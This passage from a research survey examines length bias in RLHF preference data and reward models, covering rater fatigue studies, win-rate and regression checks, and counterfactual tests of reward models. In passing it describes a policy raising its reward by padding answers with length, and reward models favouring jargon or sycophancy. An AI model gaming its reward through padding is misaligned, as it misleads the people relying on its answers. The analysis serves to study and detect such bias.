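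Length bias may be strongest when the content gives raters little basis for preferring either answer. The form still requires them to choose one, and length is one of the few differences they can see without reading.

### Judging for hours

The largest relevant study of fatigue, *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022), analyzed several hundred thousand labels from judges who rated search results for Microsoft Bing. The judges scored one web page at a time for how well it answered a query. Microsoft trained and audited them and paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush.

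Thomas and colleagues defined a session as a stretch of work without a break of more than an hour, and compared labels from different points in it. As a session went on, scores rose by about 1.09 points per hour on a 100-point scale, consecutive scores grew more alike, and each label took on average 0.16 seconds less than the one before. Practice could explain the speed, but it doesn't explain why judges converged on good scores regardless of the page. They think that a tired judge finds it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check. They acknowledge that the layout may have made the buttons for good scores easier to click.

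A drift of one point in a hundred matters because rival versions of a search engine usually differ by only a few points. Its effect on comparisons is harder to predict. A rater who becomes more generous to every answer would raise both scores by the same amount, so the generosity would cancel out. But the reduced checking might carry over, and raters would then choose based on whatever they can see at a glance.

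Tiredness does not always make judges more generous. The same Bing judges gave their lowest scores between 2 and 6 a.m. and scored almost 2 points above average at 2 p.m. In April 2021, one of Bing's quality measures, which usually varied by about 0.1 points a day, fell by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight. The drop came mainly from judges in a few countries where a major religious festival had just begun, and it disappeared when Bing collected new labels. Thomas and colleagues suspect that the judges were tired or hungry but could not confirm it. If they are right, the drop is close to a natural example of rater state shift, in the opposite direction from the drift within a session. Hours worked, lack of sleep and hunger may have quite different effects, so a study of one can't replace studies of the others.

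A much smaller study, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), followed the same three students for weeks as they labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. The average number of identical labels in a row grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, rising consistently for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret these longer runs as a sign that the students were labeling on autopilot.

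The runs are weaker evidence of fatigue than they appear, because they would already average about 1.6 if each label were independent of the last and the labels came up in the proportions of the finished dataset. A batch with more neutral tweets than usual would lengthen them even if no rater was tired. The Bing judges also seem to have anchored on the first item. Their sessions that opened with a "perfect" score went on to contain about 47% more "perfect" scores than expected.

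The fall in agreement has other possible causes. The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, and the students spread them over more days. When all three students labeled a tweet within a minute of one another, agreement was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Working at the same time may keep people's standards aligned, or the students may sometimes have been in the same room. Speed didn't predict agreement in this study. The students sped up most between the first two batches, while agreement held steady, so fast labeling isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue or carelessness.

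If tired raters do go on autopilot and repeat the same response, in a preference task they would keep clicking on the left-hand answer. Software usually shuffles which answer goes on which side, so this habit would add random noise without favoring longer or shorter answers.

### Three predictions for a tired rater

Picture a rater who has been comparing answers for six hours and opens another pair, one answer of 80 words and one of 400.

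A rater might choose the short answer to save reading, as is usually assumed, if they read it, find it acceptable and pick it without fully considering the long one. Otherwise, the wish to save reading doesn't favor brevity, because a rater can also pick the long answer without reading it. The first behavior is plausible, since the Bing judges seem to have grown readier to assume that a page was adequate, and the PreferRead raters read more of the answers they chose.

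The rater might instead skim the opening of both answers and choose the long one because it looks thorough. The peer-review trial supports this, since padding raised scores for coverage the most. Those reviewers weren't especially tired, and a rater with less energy to check might rely on that impression even more.

Or the rater might stop caring and click more or less at random, as the label runs and the falling agreement would suggest.

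The overall win rate of longer answers can't separate these possibilities. Suppose that rested raters pick the longer answer 60% of the time, and that tired raters choose at random on half of their pairs and otherwise behave as before. The longer answer's win rate falls to 55%. An analyst might conclude that tired raters had come to prefer shorter answers, when they had only become less attentive. Random choices alone can't push the rate below 50%, though a real bias toward brevity could.

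Ghafouri and colleagues may have run into a version of this problem. In a second dataset, in which people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. The researchers take this as a sign that inconsistent raters lean in one direction. But random answers on a 100-point scale average around 50, so they will look lenient if careful raters score most of the prompts above that.

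Sorting pairs by which answer is better would help. The table shows how the longer answer's win rate changes as raters tire, assuming that rested raters usually pick the better answer.

| What tired raters do | When the longer answer is better | When the shorter answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the shorter answer to save reading | It wins less often | It wins less often |
| Choose the longer answer because it looks thorough | It wins more often | It wins more often |
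| Choose more randomly | It wins less often | It wins more often |

Each prediction gives a different pattern across the two columns. Some real raters might well choose short answers and others long ones, and their effects could partly cancel in the average, so an analyst would need to look at individual raters too.

No published study appears to have tested whether raters choose longer or shorter answers as they spend more time working. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning using a mood and fatigue-aware Recommender* (2025) simulates people labeling data as they tire, but it uses assumed values for how fatigue affects performance in specific tasks, because its literature review found none. In one example, performance drops by 2% each time the simulated worker passes a threshold.

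The existing preference data don't fill the gap. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items or timing information needed to check raters' consistency. PreferRead presented its pairs in random order, but ten pairs are too few to tire raters. Wen and colleagues' raters worked under conditions closer to those needed to study fatigue, making about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes.

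A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could write counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ as nearly as possible only in length, and mix them with ordinary pairs where one answer is clearly better. They would assign every pair to a random point in the working day, so that late pairs were no harder than early ones, and record breaks as well as hours. They would need roughly 1,600 choices from early in the day and 1,600 from late in the day to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point shift from an even split, or somewhat more if choices by the same rater are correlated. If pairs took as long as Wen and colleagues' comparisons, and the researchers used the first ten and last ten of each day, 29 raters could make these choices in about six working days.

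## Finding a length preference in ranking data

Developers can check preference pairs for a length preference before fitting a reward model to them. The simplest checks need only the text of the answers and a record of which one the rater chose. To find out whether tired raters chose differently, developers also need to know who made each choice and when.

### Length heuristic accuracy

Length heuristic accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the longer answer won. It should be close to 50% if length has nothing to do with the choice. Singhal and colleagues calculated it for three datasets:

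| Dataset | Pairs | Where the preferences come from | Longer answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 19,600 | Raters compared answers to open-ended questions | 55.7% |
| Stack | 100,000 | Upvotes on answers to technical questions | 59.6% |
| RLCD | 40,000 | A language model wrote a better and a worse answer on instruction | 63.1% |

Only the WebGPT figure comes directly from raters, so it is the only one that is evidence about them. The people who upvoted answers on Stack Exchange may never have compared the two answers in a pair. In RLCD, nobody chose between answers, and the 63.1% means that the language model usually wrote less when its prompt asked for an unhelpful answer. A reward model can still learn to favor length from any of these datasets.

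With 19,600 pairs, chance would typically move the figure by less than half a percentage point, so the WebGPT imbalance is real. But raters may have chosen the longer answers more often because those answers were better.

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) examined about 169,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Chosen answers were on average 2.87 words, or 16 characters, longer than rejected ones, which Oprea and Bâra call a consistent but modest bias. Most pairs were close in length, but a few differed a great deal.

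An average like this doesn't show how often the longer answer won. Suppose the winner is 10 words shorter in nine pairs out of ten and 120 words longer in the tenth. Winners are then 3 words longer on average, although the longer answer won only 10% of the time. Developers should therefore calculate both the average length difference and the longer answer's win rate.

Even a modest length difference can help a reward model predict choices. When Oprea and Bâra gave their best reward model the answer's length as a separate input, its accuracy rose from 72% to 75%. A toxicity score raised it to 78%.

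To check whether longer winners are also better, researchers can grade the answers separately from the rankings. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) did this for answers to clinical case descriptions. Winning answers were systematically longer, but they tended to score lower on the safety-critical criteria. Length did not indicate safety in these data, though it may have indicated something else that readers value, such as a fuller explanation.

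### How a small imbalance can dominate a reward model

To see how an imbalance as small as 55.7% affects a reward model, Singhal and colleagues trained one on each dataset and recorded its scores for every training pair after each pass through the data. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the difference over all passes except the first. A large positive average means that the model's scores strongly agreed with the recorded preference, and a large negative average means that they strongly disagreed.

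For most pairs the number stayed near zero, so the reward model had barely learned them. Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs by this number and calculated length heuristic accuracy for each group. The longer answer had usually won in pairs where the model's scores strongly matched the label and usually lost where they strongly contradicted it, so in both groups the model had usually scored the longer answer higher. The pattern was strongest in WebGPT, which had the smallest imbalance of the three datasets.

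An invented example shows how this can happen. In 200 of 1,000 pairs, the lengths differ greatly and the longer answer wins 78.5% of the time. In the other 800, the lengths are similar and the longer answer wins half the time. Overall, the longer answer wins 55.7% of the time, the same as WebGPT's figure. A reward model that used only length would learn to score the longer answer about 1.3 higher in the 200 unequal pairs, which would be right for about 157 of them and wrong for about 43. It would score the two answers almost equally in the other 800 pairs. A policy could then raise its score by writing answers much longer than usual.

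Reward models also get more training examples for length than for most of the features that make an answer good, because length applies to every pair. In 1,000 pairs with WebGPT's imbalance, 557 push the weight on length up and 443 push it down. Naming the right president might matter in only three of them.

The model may have been confident about some long answers because they were plainly better. That wouldn't explain the pairs it got confidently wrong, unless raters often rejected plainly better answers. However, these were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and a stronger model may learn more from the difficult pairs.

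Even if raters preferred the longer answer in only 50% of a dataset's pairs, a reward model trained on it may still favor length. After Singhal and colleagues balanced RLCD's pairs by length, the reward model's scores still correlated with length, and the policy trained on those scores still wrote longer answers than before. On Stack, however, balancing nearly eliminated the correlation.

### Regression on the length difference

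Length heuristic accuracy treats a one-word difference and a 300-word difference alike. Logistic regression uses the size of the difference, and it can include other features at the same time. In its simplest form,

P(A chosen) = σ(b × d)

where d is the length of A minus the length of B, and b is positive if longer answers tend to win.

The best-known use of this method is on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry strength to each. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added length and formatting to that regression, a method it calls style control. With length alone, the formula is

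P(A wins) = σ(strength of A's model − strength of B's model + γ × z)

Here z is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, then normalized. Dividing by the combined length makes the measure relative, so a 20-token difference gives 0.02 before normalization when the answers are 500 and 520 tokens long, but 0.33 when they are 20 and 40.

The length coefficient γ was 0.267 when length was the only style feature in the regression, and 0.249 when the regression also counted lists, headers and bold text. If one unit of z is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer longer by one standard deviation would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. The three formatting coefficients were all between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists came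 from voters preferring the longer answers that contain them.

Controlling for style changed the ranking considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting than from controlling for length, although length has by far the larger coefficient. A coefficient measures how much a feature sways votes in general, but how much a control changes a model's standing also depends on how much that model's style differs from its rivals'.

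This regression is better evidence of a length preference than a raw win rate. Because it estimates a separate strength for each model, γ doesn't rise just because good models write long answers. It depends mostly on whether a model does better than expected when its answer is unusually long for that match-up. But an answer may be longer because it contains more relevant content. LMSYS describes the analysis as observational and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. Style control would then underestimate the model's strength.

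*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) had already applied the idea to a language model that judges answers in place of people. It fitted a regression to the judge's choices, then predicted what they would have been if both answers were the same length. This raised the rank correlation between the benchmark and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The Arena didn't have style control yet, so its ranking still reflected any length preference its voters had. The improvement therefore suggests that the automatic judge favored length more than the voters did.

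Analysts have since added other features. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, includes emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. Long answers usually take longer to appear, so if voters dislike waiting, a regression that omits loading time would understate how much they like length.

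### What reading time shows

The time a rater spends on each comparison depends heavily on what there is to read, so it may not reveal fatigue on its own, even though a tired rater might hurry.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) analyzed MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 raters compared about 10,500 pairs of answers, with four raters for each pair. For a typical rater, the correlation between the length of the text and the time spent on it was 0.47, so a rater who speeds up during the afternoon may simply have received shorter answers.

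Kaufmann and colleagues asked whether quick choices indicate strong preferences, using agreement among the four raters as a stand-in for strength. Within raters, agreement was very slightly lower when choices took longer (a correlation of −0.08) and when texts were longer (−0.07). Much of the link between time and agreement came from length. These correlations don't show whether raters preferred the longer answer, because length here means how much text the rater had to read, not the difference in length between the two answers.

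Reading time didn't help train reward models either. Models that treated quick choices as strong preferences scored 47.2% on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, compared with 47.7% for models given random preference strengths and 52.6% for ordinary Bradley-Terry models. The clock in MultiPref also ran while raters answered follow-up questions and justified their choices, so times from a simpler task might reflect preference strength more accurately.

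### A test for fatigue

A better test uses time on task, meaning how long the rater has been working when the comparison appears. If t is the number of hours since the session began, the regression becomes

P(A chosen) = σ(b × d + c × d × t)

Now b is the preference for length at the start of a session, and c is how much that preference changes per hour. Time has to multiply the length difference because time is the same for both answers, so it can't by itself explain why one was ranked higher.

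Suppose b is 0.4 and c is −0.05. At the start of the session, the rater prefers an answer one unit longer than its rival 60% of the time. After six hours, the length coefficient has fallen to 0.1 and the rater prefers the longer answer about 52% of the time. After eight hours, the rater has no length preference, and later in the session the rater favors shorter answers.

Raters who sometimes click at random would also produce a negative c, so a negative c alone is not evidence of a brevity bias. To separate the two explanations, the analyst can add a measure of the difference in quality between the two answers and let its coefficient change with time too. If the quality and length coefficients shrink in proportion, raters are probably paying less attention. If the quality coefficient holds steady while the length coefficient falls, their view of length has changed. The clearest sign of a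 brevity bias would be a length coefficient below zero late in the session. The quality measure has to be good, or the length coefficient will pick up some of the effect of quality.

Prompts can also change during the day. If a platform sends essay prompts in the morning and factual questions in the afternoon, longer answers may win less often in the afternoon even if nobody is tired. The analyst should give each type of prompt its own length coefficient. A coefficient for the prompt type alone would have no effect because both answers share the same prompt, just as they share the same time. The policy that writes the answers may also change between batches, and a newer version may pad its answers more.

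Rater IDs matter because the people who work late may differ from the people who stop early. If raters who like long answers tend to have short shifts, the late labels will favor brevity even if no individual's preference has changed. With a separate b for each rater, c measures how people's choices differ from their own earlier ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose similar checks for raters under emotional strain. They would look for drift within sessions and over calendar time, and for raters who shift together when a vendor changes its policy or a developer rewrites the instructions. If nobody recorded what a rater went through, the share of distressing prompts among the rater's recent comparisons can serve as a rough substitute. Drift that tracks this exposure after controlling for topic, model version and instructions would support their hypothesis, though it would not show the mechanism.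 If the drift disappears under those controls, the hypothesis loses support.

Their detailed audit protocol examines models' answers instead of labels. It uses 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collects at least five answers to each prompt from every model. The auditor then measures features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. The auditor could easily measure length too, but a difference between models could have many causes. For example, the proposed pilot compares versions of Tulu 3, which was trained partly on preference ratings from GPT-4o, so those ratings could be one cause of a difference.

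Hidden repeats can also reveal drift. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two people label contrastive phrasing in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. The items came in random order, and 80 of each person's items were repeats. On the repeats, one person switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, and the other switched to it twice and never away. Neither result suggests drift. The second person used "annoying" more in the later of two batches, but the rate was flat within each batch, so the increase was a jump between days. Fitting a straight line through the whole sequence could easily have made that jump look like gradual fatigue.

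For preference pairs, the analyst would show raters the same pair early and late in the day and count how often they switch from the longer answer to the shorter, and how often they switch the other way. If fatigue doesn't affect their view of length, the two counts should be about equal. Random clicking complicates this slightly because it produces more switches away from whichever length raters favored at the start.

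Analysts should run all these checks batch by batch. In the Setswana tweet study by Abdulmumin and colleagues, agreement fell in later batches, yet overall agreement was still 0.76, which is "excellent" by the usual convention.

### How many labels the test needs

Suppose the analyst simply compares the longer answer's win rate early and late in the day. The usual requirements are a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a shift that is really there. The standard formula is then

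labels per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the win rate and δ is the shift. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.03, the test needs about 4,400 early labels and 4,400 late ones.

The number of labels needed depends strongly on δ because the formula squares it. A one-point shift would need about 39,000 labels per group, but a 15-point shift, as in the hypothetical fatigue example, only about 170. If fatigue had so large an effect, any developer with time records could find it quickly.

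A three-point shift is much easier to miss. If tired raters made a fifth of the labels, the shift would change the overall win rate by only 0.6 points, but at β = 0.04 the ideal policy would still multiply the odds of a short answer by about 1.8.

The formula also assumes that every label is independent, but one rater's labels tend to resemble each other. If the labels come in clusters of n and the correlation within a cluster is ρ, the analyst has to multiply the sample size by the design effect:

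1 + (n − 1)ρ

With 100 labels from each rater and a within-rater correlation of 0.02, the design effect is about 3, and the test needs about 13,000 labels per group. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 as an illustration. With those values, the design effect is 20.9, and the test needs about 92,000 labels per group.

Collecting more labels from the same people soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.02, even an unlimited number of labels from one rater gives only as much information as 50 independent labels. The three-point test would therefore need at least 88 raters in each group, however many labels each one provided.

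These figures apply when different people supply the early and late labels. If the same people supply both, their fixed tastes largely cancel, leaving the variation in how each person responds to tiredness. Having them judge the same pairs twice reduces the number of labels needed even further. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people reversed 32% of their choices after three days. At that rate, and ignoring clustering, about 2,800 pairs judged twice would be enough to detect a three-point shift, requiring 5,600 labels instead of 8,800.

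Academic studies are usually far smaller. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven raters each compared 60 pairs of stories, and the researchers plotted the time per pair to check whether fatigue made raters rush. That wouldn't reveal a change in what the raters preferred. Comparing the early and late halves of the 420 judgments would have reliably detected only shifts of about 14 percentage points or more, even if the labels were independent.

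### Why public datasets rarely permit the test

Several large datasets have enough labels but lack information about the raters and their work. HH-RLHF has only two columns, one for the chosen text and one for the rejected text. Stack and RLCD have no paid raters who could tire over a shift. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, preference datasets often include timestamps and sometimes include rater IDs, but they rarely record breaks, workload or what else a rater did that day.

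MultiPref comes closer, since it identifies its raters and has more than 40,000 labels. It also records the time spent on each comparison, but testing for fatigue requires knowing when in the working day each comparison took place.

LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a release of 140,000 conversations from the successor to Chatbot Arena. The data are hard to use for testing whether fatigue changes length preferences. Each vote has a session ID and a number giving its place in the session, but about 70% of votes are the first in their session, and the main fields include neither a rater ID nor a timestamp. After each vote, two new models take over, and both normally receive the winning answer as context, so a change in length preference between the first vote and the fifth could come from the accumulated text. The visitors also aren't working shifts, so their fifth vote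 is weak evidence of how a rater would vote in the sixth hour of a shift.

Companies that commission rankings are in a much better position, because labeling software can record the rater and the time automatically. Abdulmumin and colleagues used software that recorded both for every label, and they published the times with their dataset.

Cleaning ranking data can remove some of the evidence of rater fatigue before analysis. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete answers, failed attention checks or other unusual behavior. If tired raters fail such checks more often, a test on the remaining labels will underestimate how much fatigue affects raters, though it will still describe the labels the reward model learns from.

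## Testing trained reward models for a length preference

A reward model can learn a length preference from a skewed dataset. Researchers test for this by using the trained model to score answers of different lengths. The weakest test correlates score with length across a large mixed set of answers. Comparing answers to the same prompt is better, and changing the length of a single answer is better still.

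### Correlation across prompts and within them

A pooled correlation is the correlation between score and length across answers to many different prompts, taken together. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, calculated it for five reward models on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. One is an older model based on the language model DeBERTa, and the other four are newer, three from the developer Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). All five correlations were positive, from 0.27 to 0.61.

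These figures are hard to interpret, because some prompts need longer answers than others and some get higher scores than others. Here is an invented example with three answers to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Words in each answer | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 10, 20, 30 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 |
| How do I fix a leaking tap? | 110, 120, 130 | 3.0, 2.8, 2.6 |

Across all six answers, the correlation between length and score is +0.95. Within each prompt it is −1, because the score falls by 0.2 points for every ten extra words. A policy answers one prompt at a time, so training it on these scores would make its answers shorter, even though the pooled correlation is positive.

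The difference in scores between the two prompts doesn't mean much, since a reward model's predictions depend only on the gap between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Subtracting four points from every answer about the tap would leave those predictions unchanged, but it would change the pooled correlation from +0.95 to −1.

The within-prompt correlation avoids this problem. Researchers calculate it separately for each prompt, then average the results. Fein and colleagues did this with 64 answers to each of 512 prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and again with GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation was 0.32 when the answers were pooled but only 0.10 within prompts. Most of the apparent link between length and score therefore came from differences between prompts.

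| Reward model | Pooled, RewardBench 2 | Within-prompt, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.611 | +0.168 | +0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.465 | +0.088 | −0.024 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.369 | −0.061 | +0.030 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.296 | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.267 | +0.134 | +0.022 |

AllenAI's model resembles the invented example, with a clearly positive pooled correlation and a slightly negative one within AlpacaEval prompts. The match is imperfect because the two correlations come from different answers and the pooled one uses ranks. A developer who saw only the pooled correlation would probably expect this model to reward long answers, but on AlpacaEval it slightly favored short ones.

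A correlation of 0.10 is small but can still matter when the highest-scoring answer is chosen from many. If scores and lengths are normally distributed, the best of 64 answers scores about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.10, it would be about 0.23 standard deviations longer than average, or about 23 words longer if the lengths of answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 100 words. For DeBERTa on GSM8K, the same calculation gives about 70 words.

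Within-prompt correlation doesn't isolate length either, because the longer of two answers to the same prompt may be more complete. It can also miss a preference that changes direction. If scores rise with length up to 300 words and then fall, the correlation may be close to zero even though the reward model responds strongly to length.

### Two versions of one answer

A counterfactual pair avoids the problem of completeness by matching an answer with a longer or shorter version of itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) built such pairs for 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to be longer, and then shortened the long version, with instructions each time to change only the length. The test compared the two rewrites and left out the original answer.

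The extra rewrite is needed because rewriting can change more than length. A reward model may respond to the style of the language model that did the rewriting, and Fein and colleagues found weak correlations between reward scores and how closely an answer resembled a particular model's writing. If GPT-4o rewrites both versions, the effects of its style should mostly cancel.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four public reward models, built on language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. All four were trained on the same Skywork collection of preference pairs. On average, the reward models scored the verbose version higher in 60.1% of test pairs.

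The researchers also showed the pairs to people recruited online who had passed a screening test for AI-related tasks. Three people judged each pair, and a majority favored one side in 89 of the 100 pairs. The majority chose the verbose version in only 33.7% of those pairs. The average reward model must therefore have disagreed with the majority on at least 26% of the pairs.

With 89 pairs, each of these percentages has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the reward models' 60.1% is barely distinguishable from an even split. The gap between the models and people is more certain, at about 26 points with a margin of error of 14.

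The human preference for the shorter version was also mild. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement between raters on the length pairs, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three raters choosing at random between the two versions would average 75%. The comparison is rough because raters could also vote for a tie, which lowers agreement, but they were clearly divided. Majority voting makes a mild preference look stronger. If each rater independently picked the verbose version 39% of the time, it would win a majority in about 34% of pairs.

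Rewriting also rarely changes length alone. In an example about exercise, the short version reads that exercise "improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The long version adds jogging, cycling and a recommended 30 minutes a day, but it also mentions "muscular fortification" and cortisol, so it is both more informative and harder to read. Raters may have disliked the stiff prose more than the length, since in a separate test of jargon they chose the more technical version only 20.9% of the time. The length test is therefore weaker evidence that reward models prefer length itself than that they tolerate this kind of padding more than people do.

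### Signs that the reward model exaggerates

Even a reward model that predicts raters perfectly can look more biased than they are. Suppose 55% of raters prefer the longer version of every pair. An accurate reward model would score the longer version slightly higher, so it would pick that version in 100% of pairs. Comparing the model's choices with the raters' majority vote, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, largely removes this problem. The effect can also only exaggerate a preference that raters already have, so it can't explain why the reward models tended to score the verbose version higher when most people preferred the short one.

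The researchers found a similar mismatch when they averaged over five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The reward models tended to choose the answer with more of a feature (an average correlation of +0.36), while people slightly tended to choose the one with less (−0.12). These averages don't show how large the effect is for length alone. The reward models disagreed with people most often about jargon and vagueness, on more than half of the pairs.

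Different people labeled the reward models' training data, and they may have liked long answers more than the people in this experiment did. To check, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs and found about the same correlation between length and the recorded choice as in the experiment. The training labels therefore don't seem to have favored length much, if at all, and the reward models probably acquired at least part of the preference during fitting. Leakage could explain this if longer answers in the training data tended to be better in ways the reward model measured poorly.

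The results for list formatting show why training data alone are an unreliable baseline. When only one answer in a training pair had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. In the counterfactual pairs, the reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people who saw the same pairs chose it about as often. Comparing the models only with the training data would have made them seem to greatly exaggerate people's preference for lists. Answers in ordinary pairs differ in many ways, which can hide how much raters like a particular feature. The same could be true of length, so the direct comparison with people is stronger evidence than the check of the training data.

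A reward model can still start from a bias in its raters' choices and exaggerate it. In the training data, answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time, perhaps because some raters took technical language as a sign of expertise. A reward model could learn that slight preference and apply it to answers where the jargon isn't useful. If a dataset slightly favors long answers, the raters' bias and the reward model's exaggeration would both raise the scores of long answers.

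### Concise and verbose solutions to the same problem

Researchers can use math problems to test reward models against an answer key instead of people's opinions. For each GSM8K problem, Fein and colleagues had a language model attempt a solution 100 times, then picked one correct and one incorrect attempt. The correct attempts averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same language model then rewrote each correct attempt to be much more verbose without changing the answer, which raised the average to 477 words.

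The researchers measured how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. If verbosity has no effect on a reward model, its accuracy should be the same for both versions of the correct solution.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct solution | Accuracy, verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
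| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa's 83.7% accuracy almost certainly reflects solution length rather than good mathematical judgment. When the two solutions were about the same length, it did no better than chance. It was accurate only when the correct solution was more than twice as long as the wrong one.

The four newer models did the reverse. AllenAI's model lost 25 points, so in at least a quarter of the problems it ranked the concise correct solution above the wrong one but the verbose correct solution below it. Preferring the shorter of two correct solutions is reasonable, but here the penalty for verbosity was large enough to put wrong solutions ahead of correct ones.

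This is stronger evidence of a brevity bias than the low scores for long mathematical answers in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, because both versions here solve the same problem. But a fairly small language model wrote the verbose solutions, and a longer derivation leaves more room for mistakes, so some of the lower scores may have been deserved.

Fein and colleagues attribute the length penalty to developers, who trained the newer models on datasets curated to remove a preference for verbosity and may have overcorrected. A reward model can therefore have a brevity bias even if no rater ever chose a short answer to save reading, and nothing in this result suggests that tired raters caused the penalty.

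The content of the extra words also affects the score. In another test, Fein and colleagues added an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, which lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Even DeBERTa, which favored long solutions, lost 9.4 points. A longer answer can lose because its added words express doubt, and in a test that only counts words, this would look like a preference for brevity.

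### Pairs where voters chose the shorter answer

Rewritten answers can be artificial, so it helps to test reward models on ordinary answers too. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, used votes from the release of 140,000 Arena conversations. They selected 1,000 pairs in which the visitor had voted for the shorter answer and the other answer was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting.

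The table shows how often five reward models agreed with those votes. The last column gives their accuracy on the chat questions in RM-Bench-Hard, an existing benchmark in which the better answer has a plainer style than the worse one.

| Reward model | Agreed with votes for the shorter answer | Chose the better, plainer answer in chat |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 50.7% | 19.1% |
| GRM-3B | 36.2% | 32.6% |
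| GRM-8B | 34.1% | 30.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 22.9% | 31.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.3% | 16.5% |

On average, the reward models matched the voters' choice in only 32.8% of pairs and scored the longer answer higher in about two-thirds. Only InternLM2-7B scored the shorter answer higher in more than half of the pairs, and its rate of 50.7% across 1,000 pairs is statistically indistinguishable from half. It doesn't favor short answers in general either, since it had the second-lowest accuracy on the chat questions in RM-Bench-Hard.

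Low agreement shows that a reward model often favors the longer answer, but not that it does so more often than visitors do. Suppose visitors vote for the longer answer in 60% of such pairs and nothing else about the answers helps predict their votes. The best prediction is then always the longer answer. A reward model that made this prediction would be right 60% of the time overall, but its agreement on this benchmark would be zero, because the benchmark contains only pairs in which visitors chose the shorter answer. To measure whether a reward model exaggerates visitors' preference for length, researchers would also need the pairs in which visitors chose the longer answer.

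A poor score could also result from a preference for formatting alone, because the longer answer in each pair had at least as many headings, lists and other markup as the shorter one.

The results for Skywork's models suggest that a reward model's length preference can depend on the task. Its 0.6-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models both penalized verbose solutions to math problems, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model from the same series preferred the longer answer in 77% of the Arena pairs. The within-prompt correlations for the 0.6-billion and 8-billion models fit this pattern, since they were positive on AlpacaEval's general instructions and very slightly negative on GSM8K. This evidence is only suggestive because the tests use different models and the Arena pairs are a selected group. But if a reward model penalizes verbosity in math, it would be risky to conclude that it won't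 reward padding in conversation.

### Does length carry information?

Long answers usually contain more information than short ones, so a preference for them may be reasonable. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, develop this objection by splitting a judgment of quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

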